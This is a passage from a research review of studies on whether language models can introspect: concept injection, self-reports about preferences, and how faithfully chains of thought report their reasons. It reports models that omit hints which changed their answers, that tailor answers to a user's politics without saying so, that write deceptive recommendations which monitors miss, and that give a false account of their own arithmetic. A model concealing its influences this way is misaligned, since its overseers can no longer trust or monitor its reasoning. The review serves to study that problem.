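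The models' later choices confirmed that they had largely learned the weights. In a separate conversation, the experimenters asked the models how heavily they weighted each quantity. The correlation between the reported figures and the weights that drove the choices was 0.54 for one model and 0.50 for the other, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. Versions of the models without the training gave figures almost unrelated to those weights, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.01.

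The same comparison counted against the people in Nisbett and Bellows's study, whose explanations of their judgements closely matched outsiders' guesses. Here the models' reports were informative, while outsiders' guesses were nearly useless. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations further, to 0.74 and 0.75, for types of choice not among the examples. It also raised them for reports about preferences the experimenters had not given the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

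So models can report something about the causes of their choices, which the shoppers in the stocking study failed to do. But Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the training might have stored a fact about the model, roughly that it dislikes noisy refrigerators, and that the model retrieves this fact when asked. A person can know that about himself without observing his own thinking as he picks a refrigerator. An observer who sees enough of the model's choices can also calculate how heavily it weighs each feature, as the experimenters did. The model therefore has an advantage over someone who sees only the conversation in which it answers, but not over someone who can keep testing it. The reports also don't show what words mean to the model, because they give the influence of noise on a choice and would be just as accurate whatever "noise" meant to it.

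### Labels that the words give away

Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) tried to get models to report on their activations more directly. They recorded a model's activations as it processed short sentences describing actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". They reduced each activation to one number and used the numbers to sort the sentences into two groups. Then they showed the model a list of sentences labeled by group and asked it which group a new sentence belonged to. Because the groups came from the model's own activations, Li Ji-An and colleagues took correct answers as evidence of introspection.

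Singh and colleagues noticed that the model might be able to infer the group from the sentence alone. In one version, Ji-An and colleagues had obtained the number by training a classifier on the activations to separate wrong actions from acceptable ones, so the groups largely matched whether the action was wrong. A model could succeed by noticing that unkind acts had one label and kind acts the other, which a person could do without knowing anything about activations.

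In one test, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before training the classifier. The classifier still assigned each activation a definite number, so a model that could inspect its activations might still have predicted the groups, even though they no longer had anything to do with right and wrong. The accuracy of two Llama models fell almost to the level they would have reached by always choosing the more common label.

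Accuracy fell in the same way when Singh and colleagues repeated the test with a Qwen model that could take in enough examples to determine what the classifier was measuring. The earlier test had used fewer examples than there are numbers in an activation, which is not enough, so the task might have been too hard. The drop removes the reason for thinking that the models had shown access to their activations, but it does not prove that they had none, because an arbitrary direction among the activations may be harder to learn than a meaningful one, even for a system with some access to both.

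In another version, Ji-An and colleagues measured each activation along the line on which the activations varied most. For this version, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the average of the vectors that the model looks up for a sentence's tokens. A token's vector is the same in every sentence, so the classifiers had the signs but nothing that the model had computed from their context. The classifiers predicted the groups at least as well as the model did.

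Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in a study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), who gave models a false statement and then asked about the fact. For example, they told a model that George Auriol worked in London, when the answer on record was Paris, and asked where he worked. They used the model's activations to measure how strongly each city was present while it replied, divided the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level from examples.

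Singh and colleagues gave a classifier only the looked-up vectors for two names, such as the man's and the false city's. It predicted the level of the true answer's strength correctly 50% of the time for Llama 3 70B and 57% of the time for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 46% for Llama itself and 48% for Gemma itself. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on something as simple as how common the names are. It had no indication that anyone had made a false statement, so the models could have scored as they did without detecting any conflict between what they had learned and what they had just read.

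Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also added a vector for the false answer to the activations, and the model then predicted a higher level for that answer. This shows that the model's internal representation affects the report, but not that the report is about the representation. If the model was estimating the level from the names, changing its representation of a name would change the estimate too.

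### Training models to explain their own activations

Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe the features of their activations and the causal structure of their computations. They concluded that models have privileged access, because a model explained its own internals better than other models could.

This experiment comes closer to meaning than the others because a description of a feature can state its content. For example, if a feature is active when a text is about rivers, a good description will mention rivers, while a report of the norm would not.

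Singh and colleagues reply that the advantage follows from how models are built. A model already computes with vectors in the form its own layers produce, whereas another model must first learn how those vectors correspond to its own. This requires no special process of self-inspection.

That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the model must represent its states as its own. It is less effective against the claim of privileged access, which concerns what information a system has, not how remarkable the source is. If a woman knows her own thoughts better than her neighbour does, that is presumably partly because they occur in her brain.

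Through training, a model could learn to write "river" when a certain activation occurs, much as a speech recognizer learns to write "river" when it receives a certain sound. The description would be correct and would depend on the model's state, but it might not disclose how the model had interpreted the word "bank". To find out whether it did, researchers would also have to change that state while leaving the sentence alone, and see whether the description and the model's use of "bank" changed together.

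## Whether models that notice an injected concept can say what it is

Concept injection lets researchers change a model's internal state without changing the text in front of it. To inject "bread", they first give the model a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer, just before it starts to answer. They do the same with many other words, average those recordings, and subtract the average:

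v(bread) = a(bread) − a(baseline)

The subtraction removes what the prompts have in common, such as being requests for information, and leaves roughly what is particular to bread. Later, while the model processes an unrelated text, they add a multiple of this vector to the activation h at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + α · v(bread)

The number α sets the strength of the injection. If activations had only three numbers, with (4, 1, 3) for bread and (1, 1, 2) for the baseline, the vector would be the difference, (3, 0, 1). Adding it with α = 2 would turn an activation of (5, 2, 0) into (11, 2, 2). Real activations have thousands of numbers. The later layers process an altered activation as they would any other.

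The prompt does not reveal the injection, so a model that reliably reports one has privileged access to it. The researchers also know which concept they injected, so they can check whether the model names it correctly.

### What Claude models reported

Jack Lindsey works at Anthropic, which develops Claude. For *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, he told nine Claude models that he could inject "thoughts" into their activations. He then asked whether they detected one and, if so, what it was about. The first question tests detection (correctly reporting an injection), and the second tests identification (correctly naming the concept).

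Lindsey used 50 words, including "dust", "poetry" and "secrecy". He started each injection just before the question and continued it throughout the answer. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed detection before mentioning the word. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time at the most favourable strength and layer. That layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model. The publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so a habit of claiming to detect something cannot explain their successes.

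In one failed trial, with "ocean" injected, the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In another, the model denied any injection, mentioned "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported a thought about amphitheatres. It could have learned of the injection from its own words, as any reader could, so Lindsey did not count such answers.

Lindsey set four conditions for what he calls introspective awareness. A report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes. It must depend on that state through the model's internal processing, not through text the model has already written. The model must also register the fact about its own state before putting it into words. Lindsey did not test this last condition directly. He argued that the yes-or-no question provides indirect evidence for it, because a push towards saying "bread"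 does not by itself produce the word "yes".

Even the correct answers contain claims that nobody can check. When Claude Opus 4.1 correctly named constellations as the injected concept, it also said that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared vividly in its processing. Lindsey warned that such details may be confabulated.

Another of his tests comes closer to asking a speaker what she meant. He put the word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's side of a conversation where it made no sense, and the model called the word an accident. When he also injected the bread vector into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. The text was the same both times, so the earlier activations caused the difference in its answers. But the model had not chosen the word in either case, so its second answer was false even though it depended on the model's internal state.

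### How the right word can appear without recognition

Adding a bread vector makes words related to bread more likely in whatever the model writes, which is why researchers also call the technique steering. If a model has detected some disturbance and written "Yes, the injected thought is about", the injection still makes "bread" more likely as the next noun, so the model writes "bread". The same injection might have put bread into a poem or a shopping list. Similarly, a man asked to name any song may name one that was on his mind without his having noticed it.

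A correct name is therefore weak evidence that the model recognized its state, even if its "yes" was well founded. Lindsey saw hints of this when he injected the negatives of concept vectors. These negatives have no obvious meaning, but Claude Opus 4.1 still reported injected thoughts about as often as before. It named things such as a mirror, water and Pennsylvania, and he found no pattern in its answers. He suspected that the model made up the names but thought the detection might be genuine.

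Lederman and Mahowald generalized this suspicion, arguing that models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and that models name the right concept only because of steering.

### Thousands of apples

A replication of Lindsey's test used two of the largest openly available models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with his 50 concepts and 771 other nouns. It included 61,575 trials on Qwen, across 15 layers and five injection strengths, and 26,272 on Llama, across eight layers and four strengths. A Claude model graded the answers, and the reported rates exclude incoherent ones.

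Qwen's detection rate ranged from 3.6% to 53.9% depending on the layer, and its identification rate from 1.3% to 13.9%. Detection peaked at layer 30 and identification at layer 70. Llama's detection and identification rates both peaked at layer 30, at 31.7% and 12.9% respectively. Neither model claimed to detect anything in control trials without an injection, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama. A model with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce no false alarms in 30 trials about a fifth of the time.

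When Qwen claimed detection but named a specific wrong concept, that concept was "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases (74.8%). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. For Qwen this looks like a habit, since it gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word without any injection. Llama gives it 0.01%, and Lederman and Mahowald have no settled explanation for why it guesses "apple" so often. Excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses still tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

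If Qwen had some vague awareness of the injected concept, we would expect near misses, such as "ship" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald told their grader to accept any related word as correct, such as "cold" for "snow", and to mark a guess wrong only if it was clearly unrelated. Almost all near misses would therefore have been graded correct, so their finding that the wrong guesses had no connection with the injected concepts is weak evidence that near misses were rare. But there can't have been many, because they would have raised the identification rate, which stayed low.

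### Priming, stopping early and timing

Lederman and Mahowald then ran three experiments to find out whether they could affect identification without affecting detection.

In the usual setup, the conversation shows the model replying "Ok." to the explanation of the experiment. The priming test replaced this reply with the concept's name, such as "Bread." When the word appeared without an injection, both models still denied detecting anything. When the concept was also injected, Qwen's identification rate rose by as much as 17.7 percentage points, from 6.1% to 23.8%, and its detection rate by at most 11.4 points, from 22.7% to 34.1%. Llama's largest gains were 9.3 points for identification and 7.8 for detection. In both models, identification rose more than detection at every layer.

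So the models used a clue in the text when they named the concept. But anyone looking for the cause of a disturbance they had noticed would use such a clue, even if they already had some idea of what it was. The test shows that identification can draw on the text, but not what else it may draw on.

In the next experiment, they stopped the injection at the end of the question, so Qwen answered without it. Detection hardly changed. With injections at layers 50 to 90, Qwen mentioned the concept less often than when the injection continued, as we would expect if continued steering supplies the name. With injections at layers 20 to 40, however, stopping early made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. Lederman and Mahowald's evidence for steering is therefore weakest at these earlier layers, which include those where they consider detection most credible. They could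 reply that the injection leaves traces in the results the model stores from the prompt, and that these traces might steer the answer after the injection has stopped.

The last experiment looked at when Qwen claimed detection and when it named a concept. A grader who saw the answers a few words at a time could often tell from the first word whether Qwen was claiming detection. "Apple" and other wrong guesses appeared about 12 words in. Correct names appeared after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 when it was at layer 35.

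According to Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen guesses "apple" unless the injection has time to push it towards another word. The delay can also be interpreted more favourably, since late naming does not prove that the earlier state had no content. A person trying to recall a name may talk around it for a while before she finds it, and James thought that she already feels something specific to that name. But Qwen confidently answers "apple", unlike someone who knows that the right word has escaped her.

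### Questions that deserve a no

An injection might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey tested this with unrelated questions whose answer is no and found no increase in yes answers. Lederman and Mahowald found little increase on most of their 20 questions, though Qwen answered yes to having a special interest in fruits on 22.7% of trials.

Qwen did worse on questions that resembled the original one. The experimenters told it that on half the trials they would give it the sensation of having hands, then injected an ordinary concept and asked whether it had hands it could feel. At layer 30 and the highest strength, it said yes 29% of the time. They used the same wording to ask whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, and at that setting Qwen said yes in 16.3% of its coherent answers. It reported injected thoughts more often than it said yes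 to either question, so some of those reports probably depend on more than a tendency to agree. Still, its yes answers to the cow question make its reports weak evidence.

The experimenters also showed each model a conversation between a researcher and a different model, and asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into that other model. They made the injection into the model answering the question, which had no evidence about the other one. At many injection layers, it answered yes about as often as when asked about itself.

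At some early layers, however, the models reported injections into themselves much more often. Lederman and Mahowald originally took this gap as evidence that models have direct access to their own states. An earlier version of their paper, *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, distinguished this access from a second mechanism, in which a model infers an injection from how odd the prompt seems.

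They later noticed that the question about another model came with a much longer prompt. When they asked Qwen about itself in equally long prompts, its reports at the early layers also became rare, so prompt length may have caused the gap. They then tried a short prompt about another model, called "Chat". Qwen claimed injections far more often than with the long prompt, though often still less than when asked about itself. The remaining difference favours their original interpretation, but they say they have lost confidence in it because so much depends on the wording.

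### Models that sometimes got the concept right

Other experiments suggest that information about the concept can reach a model's answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first exchange of a conversation. They then removed the injection and asked the model about it, so any evidence of the injection had to come from results the model had stored while processing that exchange.

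When asked a plain question, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt also included a document explaining how models might have access to their earlier states, the probability was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. Someone who had asked only the plain question would have concluded that the model could not detect injections.

The experimenters also gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. They scored its choices in bits of information about the right answer, from 0 if the choices were unrelated to the injection to about 3.17 if they were always correct. With the most favourable prompt, the model scored 1.66 bits, about as much information as narrowing nine equally likely concepts to three. It picked "programming" 99.9% of the time when that was the injected concept, "death"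 89% and "truth" 86%, but it never picked "cats" or "bread" correctly. These figures come from a layer near the end of the model, because the signal weakened in the last few layers, so they show that the information was present but overstate what the model would have reported.

Random disturbance could not have produced this pattern. But Lederman and Mahowald object that the test does not separate recognition from steering. Injecting "death" may make that word more likely afterwards, and the model may then favour the number beside it on the list without recognizing anything. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that prompts which improved detection also improved identification, with a correlation of 0.68, and suggested that both depend on a common ability. In two larger models the correlations were 0.23 and 0.19, and neither was statistically significant.

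Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) make a direct comparison with steering in *Did I See It or Think It?*, which tests six models that take images as well as text. They showed Google's Gemma-3-27B a plain grey image, injected one of 150 concepts, and asked what it saw, whether it detected an injected thought, and what the thought was. It reported an injection on 44.7% of these trials, and on 31.3% it gave the exact word for the concept without claiming to see it in the image. In 972 trials without an injection, it reported one three times.

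They then made the same injections but asked for the first word that came to mind. If steering alone supplied the names, the injected concept should have come up about as often as before, but it came up only 3.3% of the time. This is the best evidence against the claim that models without special training name concepts only through steering. It is not conclusive, because a steered word may displace the model's usual answer more easily with one question than with another. The model may strongly favor a particular answer when asked for a first word, as Qwen3-235B does when asked to name a word.

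None of the other five models showed the same advantage, although one could not follow the comparison question. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61.3% of the injections but gave the exact word on only 3.3% of trials, less often than under steering alone. On 22.7% of trials, Gemma got the source wrong and listed the injected concept as something it saw in the blank image. When the image showed an unrelated object, correct reports of the injected concept, including close matches, fell from 34.7% to 2.7%.

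Models can be trained to do much better. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models on examples of injections with the correct answers. Training raised Qwen 2.5 32B's detection rate from 7.9% to 95.5%. Tested on 121 concepts that were not in the training examples, the trained model named 71.2% of them and gave no false alarms. Gemma 2 9B, another of the trained models, named the injected concept 89% of the time even when the prompt suggested a different one.

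So an injected vector does contain information about its concept that a model can learn to put into words. This does not contradict Lederman and Mahowald, whose claim concerns models not trained for the task. But Gemma had learned to read only one kind of vector. Rivera and Africa calculated their training vectors by the subtraction described above, and when they used a different method that gave vectors pointing in largely different directions, Gemma detected 1% of them. The trained models were also easier to steer into wrong answers than before, so learning to report injected concepts did not help them correct for the injection.

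### Injected thoughts and obsessive prompts

Singh and colleagues tested whether detection is specific to injections. In Lindsey's experiments, each trial contained either an injection or nothing unusual, so a model could succeed by responding to anything odd. Singh and colleagues added trials without an injection in which they told the model in the prompt that it was "obsessed with X" and that everything it wanted to say related to X.

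When the prompt contained a strange instruction and the only choices were an injected thought or nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought. That result alone isn't very damaging, because the instruction does change the model's activations and the models had no other way to report that something was odd. Singh and colleagues therefore offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Any person reading the prompt would have seen the instruction, but Llama still performed near chance and chose the injection too often, while Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two choices, also failed with three.

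These models could not tell an altered activation from a strange instruction, so their success with two choices doesn't show that they were monitoring their activations in particular. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a system could monitor the content of its states without knowing where that content came from. A person may know that she keeps thinking about the sea without knowing whether a poster or a conversation started it. The experiment therefore removes a reason to believe that the models monitor themselves but doesn't show that they don't.

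Models seem to detect a disturbance more easily if it resembles the vectors they compute in their ordinary work, so "anything odd" is also too broad a description of what they detect. Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4.1 noticed random vectors only when they were much stronger than concept vectors, and even then it noticed just nine in 100. In the grey-image test, Gemma reported none of 150 random vectors of the same relative size as the concept vectors.

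### Tracing the report through the model

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the parts of a model that produce these reports, testing detection in Gemma3-27B with 500 concepts. They found two groups of features, which are patterns of activity that each respond to something particular. "Gate" features promote the answer "No" by default. "Evidence carrier" features, in the layers soon after the injection, respond to the disturbance and suppress the gates, so the model can then report an injection.

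Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on a common set of gates. Information about the concept is therefore present when detection begins, but it may not carry through to the answer "yes". The model names the concept through largely separate mechanisms in later layers. If this account is correct, a model could detect an injection of "ocean" through features that respond to that particular vector and still guess "apple".

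Macar and colleagues also tested whether the model reports an injection merely because some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that makes it say yes. If so, pushing the activations in the opposite direction should not also produce a yes. They took pairs of concepts that the model detected fairly often and pushed the activations in both directions along the difference between the two vectors. In 23.3% of the pairs, the model reported an injection in both directions, so a single yes-direction cannot fully explain its reports.

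The same study also shows why a model's denials should be treated with caution. It examined published versions of OLMo-3.1-32B from successive stages of training. Earlier versions often reported an injection whether or not there was one. False alarms nearly disappeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Such training may also suppress correct reports. In Gemma, removing a direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The model both detected and named the concept on 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%.

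Macar and colleagues found these features using a separately trained approximation of parts of the model, which may not match its real computation exactly. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, worked with the model's own attention heads, the units that bring in information from earlier positions in the text. They marked ten words in a prompt, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked the model which word they had altered. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not rely on anything it had already written in its answer. Averaged over several ways of labelling the words, the three models identified the right one between 44% and 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten.

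A group of 32 heads in the middle layers, which Zou and colleagues call gate heads, influenced whether a model reported any change. In a later layer, one or two "router" heads helped select the word. When the researchers redirected the router heads' attention to a different word, the models most often named that word. When they restored the gate heads' normal outputs, the models tended to answer that nothing had changed, even if the router heads still had the location.

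These heads explain how a model might report that a change occurred and where, but not how it could tell an injection of "bread" from one of "justice", since the task did not require it to identify the concept.

The sentence-location study by Rubin and colleagues also gives reason not to read too much into location. By the end of the main training, the classifier that read the activations was right 99.1% of the time. The model's own accuracy had risen from chance to 89.6% before any training to make it an assistant, but it fell to 37.7% when the researchers injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

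They also tested networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. After a strong injection, a classifier could still find the altered sentence 31.5% of the time, compared with 11.5% when there was no injection. The architecture alone therefore carries some trace of where a disturbance occurred. A trained model that reports the location may be using a trace that is easy to recover, without any broader ability to examine its own computation. Like the ten-word task, this task did not require the model to name a concept.

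### What a correct name leaves out

Titchener's observers could report the sound of a word even when they could not describe its meaning. A model that answers "Yes, apple" after an injection of "ocean" has done less, because it has reported neither the word "ocean" nor its meaning. The disturbance it detected does not count as a sign either, since these models may give the same "yes" to "ocean", to "justice" or to a prompt about an obsession.

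When a model correctly answers "bread", the graders check only for the word or a close relative of it. The injected vector represents whatever distinguishes prompts about bread from prompts about other things, which may include the food, baking, and the phrases in which the word usually occurs. A correct answer does not show which of these affected the report. For example, a model that answered "bank" would pass whether the vector came from texts about rivers or texts about money.

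## Whether a model's stated reasons match how it reached its answer

Chatbot users are more likely to ask how a model arrived at a diagnosis, a sum or a piece of advice than to ask about its activations. If a user asks "How did you get that?" after the model answers, the explanation cannot have helped produce the answer. A chain of thought is written before the answer, so it may have contributed to it, though it need not have.

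A model that explains its answer afterwards is in much the same position as the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings. It may draw on information that remains from the earlier computation, but because it was trained on many human explanations, it can also write a plausible one from the question and answer alone.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported comparing a model's explanation of its answer with a partial record of the computation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and to answer in one word, so it couldn't write out its working. It answered "95".

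To find out how the model added the two numbers, the researchers replaced parts of it with an approximation built from features, such as one that responds to numbers ending in 6. They then traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer, and found two parallel paths. One path estimated the sum at about 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Together these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

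When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the researchers had found no carrying in the trace. They suggested that the model had learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to find its own way of doing sums silently.

Claude's explanation is a good justification because it shows why 95 is right, which may be what a user who asks how to get 95 wants. But it is not an accurate account of how Claude reached the answer. That judgement depends on the tracing method, whose limits the researchers acknowledged. Their approximation does not reproduce everything the model computes. The method takes as given which earlier words the model draws information from, and does not explain why it draws on those. It gave them a satisfying picture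 for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a fraction of the computation. So the case is good evidence that the model used the two paths, but weaker evidence that it did nothing like carrying. Also, nobody had trained this model to explain its own computations, as Belinda Li and colleagues later did with theirs.

### What written steps contribute

A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before it has to write something. It may not be able to calculate 47 × 36 in a single pass. If it first writes "47 × 30 = 1,410" and "47 × 6 = 282", it only has to add two numbers that are now part of its input. These steps help the model reach the answer, but they don't show how it got 1,410, which may have involved parallel paths like the ones for 36 + 59. They also leave out any other influence on the answer that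 the model didn't write down.

*State over Tokens* (2025) suggests another reason why a useful chain may be a poor report. It distinguishes reasoning tokens, which a model writes and then computes with, from reasoning text, which is the same tokens as an English reader understands them. A model begins each round of computation afresh, and anything it carries over from earlier rounds could be recalculated from the text so far, so in this respect the tokens leave nothing out. But the model may use a token for something other than what the word means to a reader. Stout's shopper could write *x* for the price of a loaf and get the right result, but a stranger reading her working would not know that it concerned bread.

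*Position* (2025), which argues against treating the tokens as thoughts, points out that some commercial models show users only a summary of them.

### Planting a hint

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In one test, every worked example in the prompt had (A) as the correct choice. In another, the prompt suggested an answer. The models chose the favoured answer more often and wrote reasoning to support it, without mentioning the pattern or the suggestion.

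Those models reasoned step by step only because they were prompted to. Developers later used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to produce reasoning models that write long chains of thought by default. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two of these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, by planting six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions from two standard knowledge tests. For example, a question might include a statement that an expert favoured one answer, or what looked like the answer key.

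To establish that a model had used a hint before checking whether it said so, researchers compared its answers to the same question with and without the hint. Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question, but answers C when the prompt adds that a professor believes the answer is C. The hint probably changed the answer, so a chain of thought that covers only the chemistry leaves out part of the reason for it.

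*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

### Whether newer models acknowledge more

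Young gave 12 openly available reasoning models, most of them released after Chen's study, the same six kinds of hint. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 of the 35,856 runs with a hint, the model switched to the hinted answer. Young then asked another model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether the chain of thought had relied on the hint. By this measure, the models acknowledged the hints in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

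These figures are much higher than Chen's, but most of the difference may come from the method. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and scored 74.8% in Young's. Young gives three likely reasons for the difference: his hints were more explicit, his grader accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the model version may have changed. Comparing older and newer models within his study is fairer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored higher than DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B (68.3%) scored higher than the earlier QwQ-32B (56.3%) from the same company. That suggests some improvement, though two pairs of models are limited evidence. Model size made little difference to the scores.

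The rates also depend heavily on how the chains of thought are graded. Young's second method first searched each chain for keywords, such as "professor", and counted any match as an acknowledgement. If there was no match, three other models voted on whether the chain contained an acknowledgement.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the word search and vote |
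|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

When the influence is a professor's opinion, the word search and Claude's judgement differ by more than 40 percentage points on the same chains of thought. If a chain says "The professor favours C, but let me work it out" and then arrives at C, the search counts it because it contains the word "professor". Claude may decide that the chain presents the answer as independent work. Both descriptions are correct, because a chain can mention an influence without admitting that it affected the answer.

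A model's final answer often omits influences that its reasoning mentions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in the answer the user would read. The reverse happened in 0.5%, and in 11.8% the hint appeared in neither. Young found a similar gap and concluded that models suppress the acknowledgement. The evidence doesn't establish suppression, because an answer usually leaves out most of the reasoning, and his prompt had asked the models to select one option. But someone who reads only the answers will still miss most of these influences.

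Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies ...*, studied a less artificial kind of influence. They tested 15 open models, including some that Young had tested and newer ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, a model helps someone with a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The prompt reveals the person's politics, either in a plain summary or through material such as emails and browsing history. This information comes in the user's own message or as the result of a tool that the model appears to have called. The researchers measured how often the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer, counting only answers that took the side the person would prefer.

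All 15 models less often stated a decision to take the person's side when they had to infer the person's preference from raw material, and also when the preference came through a tool. The drop with a tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also more often took the person's side without stating a decision to do so when the preference came through a tool, measured as a share of all counted answers, whichever side they took. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this difference by no more than 7 points. Misreading the preference is unlikely to explain these results, since each of the 11 models that took a separate test identified the preferred side more than 80% of the time.

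A model may sometimes have reported no decision to agree with the person because it made none. Each preference has two opposing sides, and between 43% and 58% of the answers agreed with the person's. A model that ignored the emails would also agree fairly often. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem, but could not eliminate it, by leaving out cases in which the model took a firm position without any cue. They also applied a stricter standard than Chen or Young, who did not require the chain to state a decision, so their results don't show whether newer models disclose hints more often. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability, roughly how well a reader of a model's reasoning can detect what the model is doing, had decreased in GPT-6 Astra.

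### What an omission shows

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to look for evidence for C, and the argument it then writes down causes it to answer C. The chain accurately records that argument but omits why the model looked for evidence for C. A reader can still check the argument, but can't tell from the chain whether the model would have answered C without the professor's opinion.

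An omission therefore shows that the report is incomplete, but not that the model made up the rest. In some cases it may not show even that, because Young asked each question only once without a hint, and a model that could easily give either of two answers might switch after any change in the wording. Models may also omit some kinds of hint more often than others. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

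*Think Before You Lie* (2026) also examined reasoning, but without planting anything in the prompt. Google's Gemma 27B reasoned about whether to be honest or deceptive and then made a recommendation. Gemini 3 Flash read the reasoning up to the sentence before the decision became clear and predicted the recommendation. The sample was split evenly between honest and deceptive outcomes. Gemini correctly predicted about 97% of the honest cases but only about 53% of the deceptive ones, although Gemma had written nearly 1,000 words and was over 90% confident in its recommendations.

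The paper describes the second figure as no better than chance, which makes the reasoning sound less informative than it was. If Gemini predicted deception for only 3% of the honest cases and 53% of the deceptive ones, its predictions of deception were nearly always right. But it missed almost half of the deceptive cases, in which the reasoning seemed to lead up to an honest recommendation.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines whether models recognize when their written reasoning makes no sense. The researchers collected answers that contained a blatantly illogical step and gave them back to the same model in a separate conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found an illogical step in all 13 of its own flawed answers, which the researchers took as a sign that the strongest models are aware of such errors. But Claude also reported illogical steps in 40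 of the 56 other answers, so it readily found fault with answers in general. Any careful reader could also spot such an error in a finished text, so Claude's success doesn't show that anything in its activations marked the step as an error while it was writing.

### Reasoning copied from another maze

All these experiments take it for granted that the words in a chain of thought mean to the model roughly what they mean to us. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether reasoning has to make sense in order to help. They trained small models from scratch to find a path through mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Before giving the path, a model had to write out a search in the style of A\*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route. A\* gives each cell *n* a score,

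f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start to that cell and h(n) is an estimate of the number still to go. The algorithm always explores the cell with the lowest score next. Because the rules are exact, a program can check every line of the written search, which nobody can do with pages of English.

A model trained on 500,000 mazes with only their solutions solved 10.0% of new mazes, while a model that also learned from written searches solved 79.9%. But a correct answer did not always depend on a correct search. On a second type of maze, a model also trained on written searches solved 56.2%, and in nearly a fifth of those successes the search it wrote broke the rules.

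The researchers then shuffled the training data so that each maze was paired with the search for a different maze. A model trained on this data learned to write searches unrelated to the maze it was given, and none of them was valid. Yet it solved 83.3% of the first type of maze, slightly more than the model trained on correct searches. On the second type, training on shuffled searches raised the success rate from 56.2% to 89.1%.

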